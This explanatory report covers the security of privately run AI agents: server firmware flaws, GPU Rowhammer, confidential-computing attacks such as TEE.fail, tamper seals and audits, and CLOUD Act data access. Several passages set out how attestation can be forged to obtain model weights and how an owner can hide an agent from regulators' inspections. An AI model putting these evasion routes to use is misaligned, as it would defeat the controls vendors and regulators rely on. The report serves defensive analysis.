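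Supermicro's controllers check the signature on new firmware before installing it, but on the affected boards the table listing which parts to check was in the uploaded file itself. An attacker could move the genuine code to an empty part of the file, point the table at it and put malicious code in its old place. The check would then pass because the controller was checking the genuine code, and the malicious code would be installed.

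Supermicro patched this flaw in January 2025. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. The Hacker News (2025) gives the two new flaws severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4. The scores are probably lower than AMI's because the attacker first needs administrator access to the controller, but a weak password can be enough to get it. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, then defeated the next round of fixes. Patches that worked came out in January 2026, a year after the first, so an owner who had installed every update on time would have been vulnerable for the whole year.

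### AI servers and accelerators in 2026

Moore and colleagues used AI models to analyse the firmware of controllers and similar devices, and confirmed 123 flaws in products from 31 vendors. They rated 23 of them critical or high. Most require a login, but a few do not. On the public internet, the share of management devices that an attacker could easily take over without a password rose from 2 to 23 per cent once Moore counted the new flaws. In a sample from inside corporate networks, it rose from 8 to 29 per cent. The internet figure is probably too low, because the total includes decoys set up by researchers and defenders, which made up about a fifth of the addresses.

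Open-source controllers had serious flaws too. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a September post on the blog of Moore's company runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login. Some older problems have no patch. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 controllers on the internet with a weakness that dates from 2013. The weakness comes from IPMI, an old remote management standard that requires the controller to send a scrambled form of the password before the user has logged in. Owners can turn IPMI off, or at least choose a password too long to guess.

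*Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) describes a flaw that caused alarm in October. The flaw is in EDK2, the shared open-source code from which nearly all the big server makers build their boot firmware. An attacker can exploit it only on machines that start up over a network, as many in data centres do, so a small owner whose single server starts from its own disk is not exposed.

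NVIDIA's desktop DGX Spark needed a firmware update in August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) scores the flaw 8.2 and says an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine could use it to run code in the firmware. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists versions before 1.110.13 as affected and also covers flaws in NVIDIA's software for running agents. A company would expect its IT department to follow such notices, but someone who bought a DGX Spark for a home agent may not know they exist.

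In larger AI systems, a second controller can manage the accelerators. GCVE (2025) records a flaw in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that lets someone with administrator access to the main controller gain administrator access to the second one.

An attacker can also get in through the accelerator's memory. Reading one row of a memory chip often enough can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, to change the tables that determine which memory a program may reach. A program without special rights could then read everything on the card, including the weights of another user's language model. The driver also trusts some data the card writes, so the program could then take full control of the server.

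The attack as shown works only when the card's error correction is off. Many owners leave it off because it can reduce the card's speed by up to 10 per cent and its memory by 6 per cent. Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on server accelerators such as the H100, which use a different kind of memory. But malware in a sandbox with access to a vulnerable card may be able to escape.

### Tampered hardware

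In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly worked through the management controller. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

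The story is best treated as unproven, although the technique is feasible. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a chip costing about two dollars onto a Cisco firewall and used it to open a back door.

The evidence of tampering during delivery is much better. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that described how its staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to chosen targets, opened the boxes, installed implants and sent the equipment on. Photographs showed staff at work on a Cisco package. Another leaked NSA document described an implant for the boot firmware of Dell servers, and such an implant would not need an extra chip.

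These operations targeted particular buyers and required a government that could divert parcels. An ordinary company is far more likely to suffer from an unpatched controller or a second-hand part. Moore warns that many controllers accept information from network cards, power supplies and other components on the board without authenticating them, so a counterfeit or used component could attack the controller from inside the case. Anyone who buys a used AI server should reinstall all its firmware from the maker's files, although malware like iLOBleed could fake the reinstallation too.

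### One rack compared with a cloud

Large cloud companies can protect and update firmware in ways that a small owner cannot. Google designed the Titan security chip, which checks a server's boot firmware before the main processor runs it, and Amazon moved much of its server management onto chips it designed. A cloud company can test a patch on a few machines, then move its customers' work elsewhere while it updates the rest. It can also press a supplier to fix a flaw. A company with one rack has to wait for the server maker and then stop its agents during the update.

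Small owners also neglect simpler precautions. Among corporate servers, Moore found 694 HPE controllers in 84 organisations that still had the password from the factory label. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware HPE had released for the model, so someone had probably kept the firmware updated without ever changing the password.

Rented machines are not necessarily better maintained than owned ones. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that one customer of a rented server could leave malicious controller firmware behind for the next. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out graphics cards with error correction off by default. Customers generally can't inspect the controller or choose its settings, so they have to rely on the provider's word or on remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running.

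An owner can take some precautions that a cloud customer cannot. Moore advises turning off IPMI and the internal connection that lets the server command its controller, and giving each controller a unique username and password. The controller should also have its own network port, on a separate network that only administrators can reach. Many boards let the controller share the server's ordinary port, so an owner can expose it to the internet without realising. Isolating the management network costs little and would have kept outsiders from reaching the AMI flaw, but it does not protect against malware already on the server if the internal connection is still on.

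### What an air gap stops

Turning off the network in the operating system is not enough to air-gap a machine, because the management controller may have its own network cable. With a real air gap, an attacker on the internet cannot reach the controller or the agent, and malware cannot send prompts or passwords to its author over the network. The air gap also prevents a vendor from changing the software remotely, and anyone from switching off the chips by a method that needs a connection.

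An air gap does not stop anything that people carry in. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have reached their isolated control systems on USB drives. The owner of an air-gapped agent also has to carry in model weights, packages and firmware updates, any of which may already be malicious. Updates tend to arrive later too, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer. An air gap also does not prevent tampering before delivery or stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive.

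Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers through fan noise, blinking lights and stray radio signals. These methods need malware on the machine and a receiver nearby, and they are slow. At 1,000 bits per second, a 20-character password would take less than a second to leak, but a 20-gigabyte model would take about five years.

For many owners, the main drawback of isolating an agent from outside networks is that it loses outside services. Without email or the web, it cannot answer messages, though it can still search a hospital's records or write software. A compromise is to run the model locally and let the agent connect only to a short list of addresses. But data can leak through any address on the list, and a mail server will deliver to anyone. Even with no outside connection, an agent with too many permissions can delete every file on the isolated network.

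## Hardware that keeps the machine's operator out

Confidential computing is meant to give people privacy from a cloud company even when they have to use its machines. The processor encrypts a running program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds, and remote attestation lets a customer check that the protection is on. If both worked perfectly, possessing a machine would no longer let anyone read or alter what runs on it.

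Intel sells two versions for servers. SGX protects part of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its data-centre accelerators. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

### From measurement to key

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to work through patient records on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA accelerator. The hospital keeps the records encrypted until the server passes a check on both chips, along the lines that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes:

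1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement.
2. The hospital sends a random number that it has never used before. Each chip has to include the number in its report, so the operator can't present an old one.
3. Each chip signs its report. The processor's report contains the measurement, and the accelerator's shows which firmware it runs and whether its protected mode is on.
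4. The hospital checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, and that the measurements match software it has already examined.
5. If everything matches, the hospital sends the key to the records over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine.

The key comes last, so a machine that fails the check never gets anything worth stealing.

This hardware prevents the cloud company from seeing the agent's work or changing its software unnoticed, but the company can still stop the agent by switching off the server. Designers of these systems generally accept this. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about large models, explicitly leaves such denial of service out of scope.

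The hospital still has to trust the chip makers, including their secret keys and closed firmware. It also has to trust its own software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, notes that the hardware protects the environment, not the program inside it. If a planted instruction hijacks the agent, the agent can email the records to a stranger even though the TEE is working correctly.

### The cost in speed

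Confidential computing used to be too slow or too limited for large models, but this is no longer a good reason to avoid it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with protection on and off on one server with eight B200s, a recent NVIDIA accelerator.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one accelerator, with well-tuned software | Under 1% |
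| Inference on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |
| Inference with unsuitable software settings or workloads | 30–40% |

The arithmetic runs at full speed. The delay comes from communication, because the processor must encrypt each instruction it sends to the accelerator, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test, one step of generating text took 181 separate instructions, and protection lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software bundled the instructions, protection lengthened the step only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Accelerators also encrypt the data they exchange with each other, which explains most of the slowdown in training.

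Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may well want the figures to be low. But their comparison is careful, and earlier results are consistent with it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a loss of under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Agents may lose more performance than the headline figures suggest. Long prompts with short answers are among the workloads that lost the most, and an agent often sends its whole history to get back a single command. A server that keeps the earlier part of the history ready for reuse should avoid much of this loss.

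### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known use of attestation protects ordinary users from the company that serves them. When a request is too demanding for an Apple phone or computer, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a service Apple introduced in 2024. The device first checks the servers' certificates and measurements, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers delete the data after answering, and Apple's own engineers cannot open a remote command line on them, even during an outage.

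Apple publishes the measurement of every version of the software in a log that it can't secretly rewrite, and devices won't use a server whose software is not in the log. Outside researchers can compare the log with the software. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, so devices could use servers running a version for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

Unlike most of the industry, Apple planned for an attacker who can open the server. It photographs the components in high resolution at the factory, seals each server and arms a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data centre, several teams check them again while an outside observer watches. Apple also hides who sent each request, so an attacker who broke into one server could not steer a chosen person's requests to it.

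In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where Google has custody of the machines and Apple controls the software. The new servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA's protection and Google's Titan chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company supplements confidential computing with a permanent record of every machine in the fleet, and that it requires attestation from at least two independent makers for parts that could leak user data. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

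Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both from 2025, have similar aims. As with a zero-retention contract, the provider has no stored requests to search if it later suspects misuse. With these systems, any misuse classifier would also have to run inside the TEE.

### Weights on a customer's premises

A vendor can also use the same check to protect a closed model from the customer who holds the machine. The vendor delivers the weights encrypted and releases the key only after the customer's server attests that it is running the vendor's approved software. The customer can then use the model but cannot copy the weights in usable form. An air-gapped site has no connection for this exchange, so someone would have to carry the attestation report and the key by hand, or the vendor would have to install its own checking device on the site.

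This arrangement can also restore some of the control the vendor gave up by delivering the model. If the server needs a new key every time it restarts, the vendor can refuse to send one. Anthropic told the American courts that it could not shut down the copies of Claude it had delivered. A vendor that protected its weights this way might not be able to make that claim, and a military customer would probably want the key stored on site.

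### Proof for a regulator

A regulator could get proof of what a private machine runs without seeing the owner's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives examples for developers, such as proof that they ran a particular safety test or kept training below a limit. For a private agent, the equivalent might be proof that the machine runs an approved model with a logging program switched on.

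Ansari thinks this still needs research, partly because NVIDIA's protection did not yet cover several accelerators working together. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight accelerators suggest that it now does, at least within one server. They did not measure work spread over several servers or test whether the protection withstands an attack.

The hospital, the vendor and the regulator all rely on the same signatures, but the hospital chose its cloud company and can leave. The vendor has to worry about a customer, and the regulator about an owner who may not want to be regulated. Both the customer and the owner have a reason to cheat and physical possession of the machine.

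### The 2025 attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Protection affected | Cost of equipment | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | The secrecy of protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation |
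| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's protection | Under $1,000 | The secrecy of protected memory, and Intel attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and they warn that maintenance staff or a government could use it on a cloud server without leaving a trace. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its reports. WireTap worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to current servers.

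The attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. As long as the encryption key stays the same, identical data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn to recognise values without the key. Intel's earlier protection for PCs did not have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 megabytes, and servers needed up to a terabyte. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that Intel told them it cannot fix the weakness in existing processors with an update.

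TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date status, which let them sign reports for software running with no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. This worked without breaking NVIDIA's chip because customers rely on the processor's attestation to confirm that the accelerator belongs to the same machine. A dishonest customer of a closed model might use a forged report to obtain the key to the weights.

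Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That is an obstacle for a burglar or a technician with a few minutes alone in a data centre, but not for the machine's owner, who already controls the operating system and has all the time they need.

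The makers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and AMD gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) rates confidentiality under physical attack as "Partial" and protection against attacks that put old data back into memory as "No".

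The makers have a point, since a cloud company's guards and locked doors are supposed to stop intruders, but many customers bought the technology so that they would not have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues tested blockchain services that use it for this purpose, some of which let anyone join with their own machine if it passes attestation. One of them, Secret, was worth about $57 million and shared a master key among all its validators, the machines that run the network. By attacking a single node, the researchers obtained the key and could read what the whole network was supposed to keep private.

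### New findings and partial fixes

Researchers also found attacks in 2026 that work without opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud company uses its control of the motherboard's firmware to read protected memory and forge reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker extracts the secret while the processor runs outdated firmware, but the secret also undermines later reports that the firmware is up to date.

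A third finding, from May, is that an operator could recover users' prompts to a language model from a server protected by Intel TDX. The operator could do this without decrypting anything, by watching which parts of memory the software used while it split the text into tokens. Software can disguise these patterns of memory use, but the researchers regard that as a short-term remedy and want changes to the hardware.

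Chipmakers can fix some of these problems. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a check of the memory layout when the machine starts, and the attestation report shows whether the check took place. AMD also patched a flaw in its security processor in December 2025, even though exploiting it required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the patch as an extra layer of defence outside the company's stated protection. Fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail, however, requires new hardware, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks it unrealistic to wait for that.

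The industry has started to certify who has physical custody of a machine. Every protected processor has a unique identity, which appears in its attestation report or in the certificates behind the report. Under Sakurai's scheme, a bank or cloud company signs a list of the processors in its own buildings. A customer performs the normal attestation, then checks that the processor is on the list. A report forged on a machine in someone's garage would fail because it would carry that machine's identity, which isn't on the list. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

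Intel has a similar plan. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a format for signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD can give a cloud company a signing key, and reports signed with that key identify the company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may have to visit a machine before voting to add it.

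These certificates help the hospital in the example. A large cloud company has guards and a reputation to protect, and few of its staff have both access to the memory and control of the operating system. The hospital still benefits from confidential computing, which keeps out most administrators and any remote hacker, provided the known flaws are patched. But attestation was supposed to spare the hospital from trusting whoever has custody of the machines, and relying on the new certificates means trusting them again. Sakurai's scheme assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines at all.

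A certificate of ownership is much less useful to a regulator. It may prove that a server belongs to the company the regulator suspects, and that company can open the server's case at any time.

### Seals and inspections

Ansari argues that hardware for regulators doesn't need to be impossible to break, as long as breaking it leaves evidence. International nuclear inspectors work on this principle. They cannot prevent a country from diverting uranium, but seals, cameras and visits make it hard to do so secretly. For AI, Ansari discusses a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that monitors it. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secrets or destroys part of itself.

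A sealed enclosure would deal with the main weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed. Battering RAM, one of those attacks, leaves no trace in the software, but an attacker has to open the server to use it, and a good seal would show that the server had been opened. Sealing is feasible, since Apple already seals its servers and has outsiders watch the checks. The enclosure would have to cover the processor's memory too, or the accelerator would need a way to prove what it runs without relying on the processor.

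Ansari expects companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties to attack mainly through software, and expects physical attacks to come from better-resourced groups and governments. That looks too optimistic, because the equipment for a physical attack costs under $1,000. Ansari's other argument, that even a government could not tamper with thousands of chips one by one, is stronger. If each report includes the processor's identity and the regulator keeps a register of processors, an owner cannot easily use one stolen key to fake reports from a thousand machines.

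An owner who wants to hide an agent may need to tamper with only one server. Suppose an inspector opens 100 of a company's 1,000 sealed servers at random, and any tampering is visible. If the company has tampered with 20 of them, the inspector has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has tampered with a single server, the chance is 10 per cent. Such inspections would probably expose a large operation but could easily miss a small one. They would do little to protect a vendor's model weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

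Repairs are another difficulty, because a technician who replaces a failed memory module has to break the seal. The regulator would need to supervise the repair or trust a contractor to reseal the server. FlexHEG also does not exist yet, and its designers said that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on it. Inspectors could begin sooner, but only at sites they know about and are allowed to enter.

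An owner can also keep one sealed server for the inspector and run the agent on another computer. Attestation covers only the machine that produces it, so it would not reveal the second computer. A regulator or vendor can require seals and inspections when the owner wants something in return, such as a licence or a copy of a closed model. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on an ordinary graphics card needs neither a licence nor a closed model.

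## Whose law reaches the agent's data

A court can order a company to hand over any data the company can read. An AI agent's logs are particularly revealing because they combine the user's requests, the files the agent opened and the results of its commands. Companies that want to keep such records from foreign governments usually start by asking about data residency, which is the country where a vendor stores the records. Data sovereignty, which is about whose laws and orders apply to the data, depends more on who runs the servers than on where they are.

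Microsoft finished a programme in 2025 to store and process its European customers' data in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. But Microsoft is an American company and still has to obey American courts.

### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress changed the law in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. In findings recorded in the U.S. Code, Congress said that investigations were suffering because investigators could not get data held abroad by providers under American jurisdiction.

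The main rule, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to preserve or disclose a customer's communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The rule covers companies that provide electronic communications, such as email, and companies that store or process data for the public. This includes a cloud company that stores an agent's logs and, most likely, a vendor that runs the whole agent.

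*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire 2020) explains that the legal test is now whether a company has possession, custody or control of the data, rather than where the data is located. The word "control" leaves the most room for argument. In civil cases, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, while others ask only whether it could get them in practice. On the second view, an American parent company that can log in to its French subsidiary's servers controls everything on them. If the subsidiary has locked its parent out, the parent has a better argument for refusing to hand over the data.

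Under the Act, the police still need a warrant to read the content of messages, and a judge must find probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. Microsoft also points out that the Act can apply to a provider with "minimum contacts" with the United States, so a European cloud company with American business may be covered.

The law firm Osler lists similar powers in Canada, Britain and the EU, where the e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 2026. Under that regulation, a court in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. European governments can hardly object to this principle, but they do object to an American judge being able to apply it to data in Europe without involving a European court.

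### A warrant for logs in Paris

Suppose a French engineering firm runs a purchasing agent on servers that an American cloud company operates in Paris. An American prosecutor suspects one of the firm's suppliers of bribery and wants the agent's logs.

The prosecutor can first ask the cloud company to preserve the logs. Under the U.S. Code, the company must then keep them for 90 days, and the prosecutor can renew the request for another 90. No judge has to approve the request. If a judge then issues a warrant, the prosecutor sends it to the cloud company, whose staff copy the files. No officer has to travel to Paris or be present for the copying. The judge can also forbid the company to tell its customer.

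Two European laws restrict the disclosure of data to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, the American authorities would ask the French authorities, who would obtain the logs under French law. Article 48 does not rule out the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but few of them fit a criminal investigation.

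Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to take measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data where this would conflict with European law. If no treaty applies, a company may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review the company's objections, among other conditions. The company may hand over only the minimum, and it must tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for a criminal investigation.

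An agent's logs usually contain both personal and non-personal data. A message from a salesperson at the supplier is personal data, but a table of steel prices in the same transcript is not, so the cloud company would have to apply both laws to a single file.

Neither law physically prevents the transfer, so the cloud company has to choose whether to comply. The American court can fine it for contempt if it refuses, and a European regulator can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it complies without a valid ground under the GDPR. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges such conflicts and presents agreements between governments as the solution. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special procedure for challenging a warrant that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has such an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Neither France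 nor the EU had one by the end of 2025, so the company in the example could only ask the judge to take French interests into account as a matter of courtesy between states.

Encryption can spare the cloud company the choice. If the French firm alone holds the key, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable text. This works well for archived logs, but it is harder when the cloud company runs the agent, because the harness has to read the logs as it works. The firm would then need confidential computing to keep the key from the cloud company's staff.

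### What the American providers told France

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux replied under oath, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it), according to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that Microsoft said it would provide the data if compelled.

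The answer accurately described the CLOUD Act, though newspapers treated it as a confession. Any American provider would have had to give the same answer.

In May 2026, an inquiry by the National Assembly, the lower house, asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a similar question. It wanted to know whether they would have to hand over French data if an American judge had approved the request and every appeal had failed. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) shows that two of them were reluctant to answer. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, replied several times that Microsoft contests such requests in court. Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical and said the law could not require a company to provide data it had no technical means of reading. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said that Google complies with judges, whether German,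 Canadian, Chilean, American or French. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, concluded that all three would hand the data over.

David's answer had some substance, though. AWS says its server hardware prevents its staff from reading customers' data, and De Bilbao said Microsoft could not hand over data whose encryption keys were in the customer's own vault. If these claims are right, encryption protects such a customer's data, and locating the data centre in France adds nothing to that protection.

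### How often it happens

Microsoft publishes the most useful figures. They cover requests from police and courts worldwide for the data of "enterprise" customers, generally organisations that have bought more than 50 user licences.

| Period | Requests worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored outside the US, went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
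| Second half of 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| First half of 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Second half of 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

EFTA consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. According to Microsoft, the European customer in the first half of 2025 was a US government contractor. Many requests produce no information. Microsoft had to provide information in 38 per cent of cases in the second half of 2024, and a year later it put the figure at 49 per cent.

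The total over two years is 14 customers, or about one for every 50 requests. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* gives a much smaller figure, 0.008 per cent, because it divides by all the demands the company receives, most of which concern consumers. Neither figure measures the risk to a typical business, which is certainly low, since the vast majority of Microsoft's business customers never appear in these reports.

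According to PPC Land, Carniaux told the senators that no European company had been affected in recent years, which fits the figures for 2024. De Bilbao's testimony that there was one case involving a private company in three years is harder to reconcile with the reports, which show one European customer in each half of 2025. De Bilbao may have meant only French companies, or left out the government contractor.

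Small firms are also missing from the table because customers with 50 licences or fewer, such as a five-person design studio in Lyon, generally count as consumers. American law enforcement made 5,587 demands for consumer data in the second half of 2025, of which 115 were warrants for content stored outside the United States.

AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* reports no disclosures to the US government of business or government customers' content stored abroad since 2020, when AWS began publishing the figure. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to agents, because the content it holds is mostly prompts and answers. According to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed some in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It received another 224 requests for information such as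 names and payment details. These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI usually has something to hand over when a court asks for content.

The largest gap in these figures is requests from intelligence agencies. Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a separate warrant for each target. Companies may publish only rough ranges for the number of requests. Geraud de Lescazes told the French inquiry that Google reports a range of 0 to 500, and that its French staff know nothing more precise. David said that AWS's figure of zero included secret requests. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chair, doubted that anyone could report an exact number if some requests were secret, and said Congress was unlikely to keep debating a law that nobody used.

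### A Canadian order for data in Europe

European cloud companies often present themselves as the alternative to American ones. The largest is France's OVHcloud. On 19 April 2024, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained an order for subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses. The addresses belonged to OVHcloud servers in France, Britain and Australia, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. The police could have asked the French authorities for help under a treaty, but they went through OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary.

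A 1968 French law forbids companies to give certain information to foreign authorities outside treaty channels. In 2025, a judge in Ottawa nevertheless ordered both the parent company and the subsidiary to hand over the data. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), written by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, says that cases rarely get this far. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that the decision alarmed the French government.

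On 31 July, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. It said they would fight the charges, and that France had promised to process a treaty request within weeks. Its main argument is that each subsidiary is legally independent, so a customer's data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored.

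Canadian lawyers disagree about how far such orders reach. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes an earlier case in which a court ordered Facebook to produce the details of an Instagram account. The court reasoned that Facebook had a "virtual presence" in Alberta, so the data's location did not matter. But Geist (2026), a law professor in Ottawa, writes that a Canadian production order has no force abroad and that Google, for example, has no duty to obey one. Geist was discussing Bill C-22, which would create a separate order for foreign companies. If existing orders reached those companies, the police would have less need for the bill.

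Whatever the courts decide, buying from a European company is evidently not enough to keep data under European law alone. Another country can put pressure on a provider that has an office, staff or money there. A purely local provider is less exposed but may be less able to afford years of litigation on a customer's behalf.

### The ChatGPT logs

A provider can also receive a court order because of its own legal disputes. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them, but it now had to keep them indefinitely for hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

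The order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and OpenAI's API. Someone who ran an agent on their own computer but called an OpenAI model could therefore delete their copy of the session, while OpenAI had to keep its own. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep, and it excluded ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions. A ChatGPT user asked to join the case to oppose the order, but Wang refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

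OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion schedule but kept the logs it had already set aside. The dispute then turned to which logs the newspapers could read. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld this order too, on 5 January 2026.

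Wang issued the first order because a court cannot decide a case about what a chatbot produced if the records are deleted every month, and because the newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats. The sample was a compromise, since the newspapers had originally asked for 120 million conversations. Still, users had no practical way to protect themselves once the logs were on OpenAI's servers. Removing names helps less with an agent's transcripts than with a question about cooking, because a transcript may contain a whole contract or a company's source code.

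### What Europe counts as sovereign

European governments have responded by defining which cloud services they consider sovereign. In October 2025, the European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The framework has five levels, and the Commission uses it to compare bidders when buying cloud services for EU institutions.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sovereignty | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control under foreign law |
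| 1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce |
| 2 | Data sovereignty | EU law is enforceable, but the service depends substantially on outsiders |
| 3 | Digital resilience | EU companies have strong but incomplete influence, and outsiders have little control |
| 4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU has complete control, with no critical dependence on outsiders |

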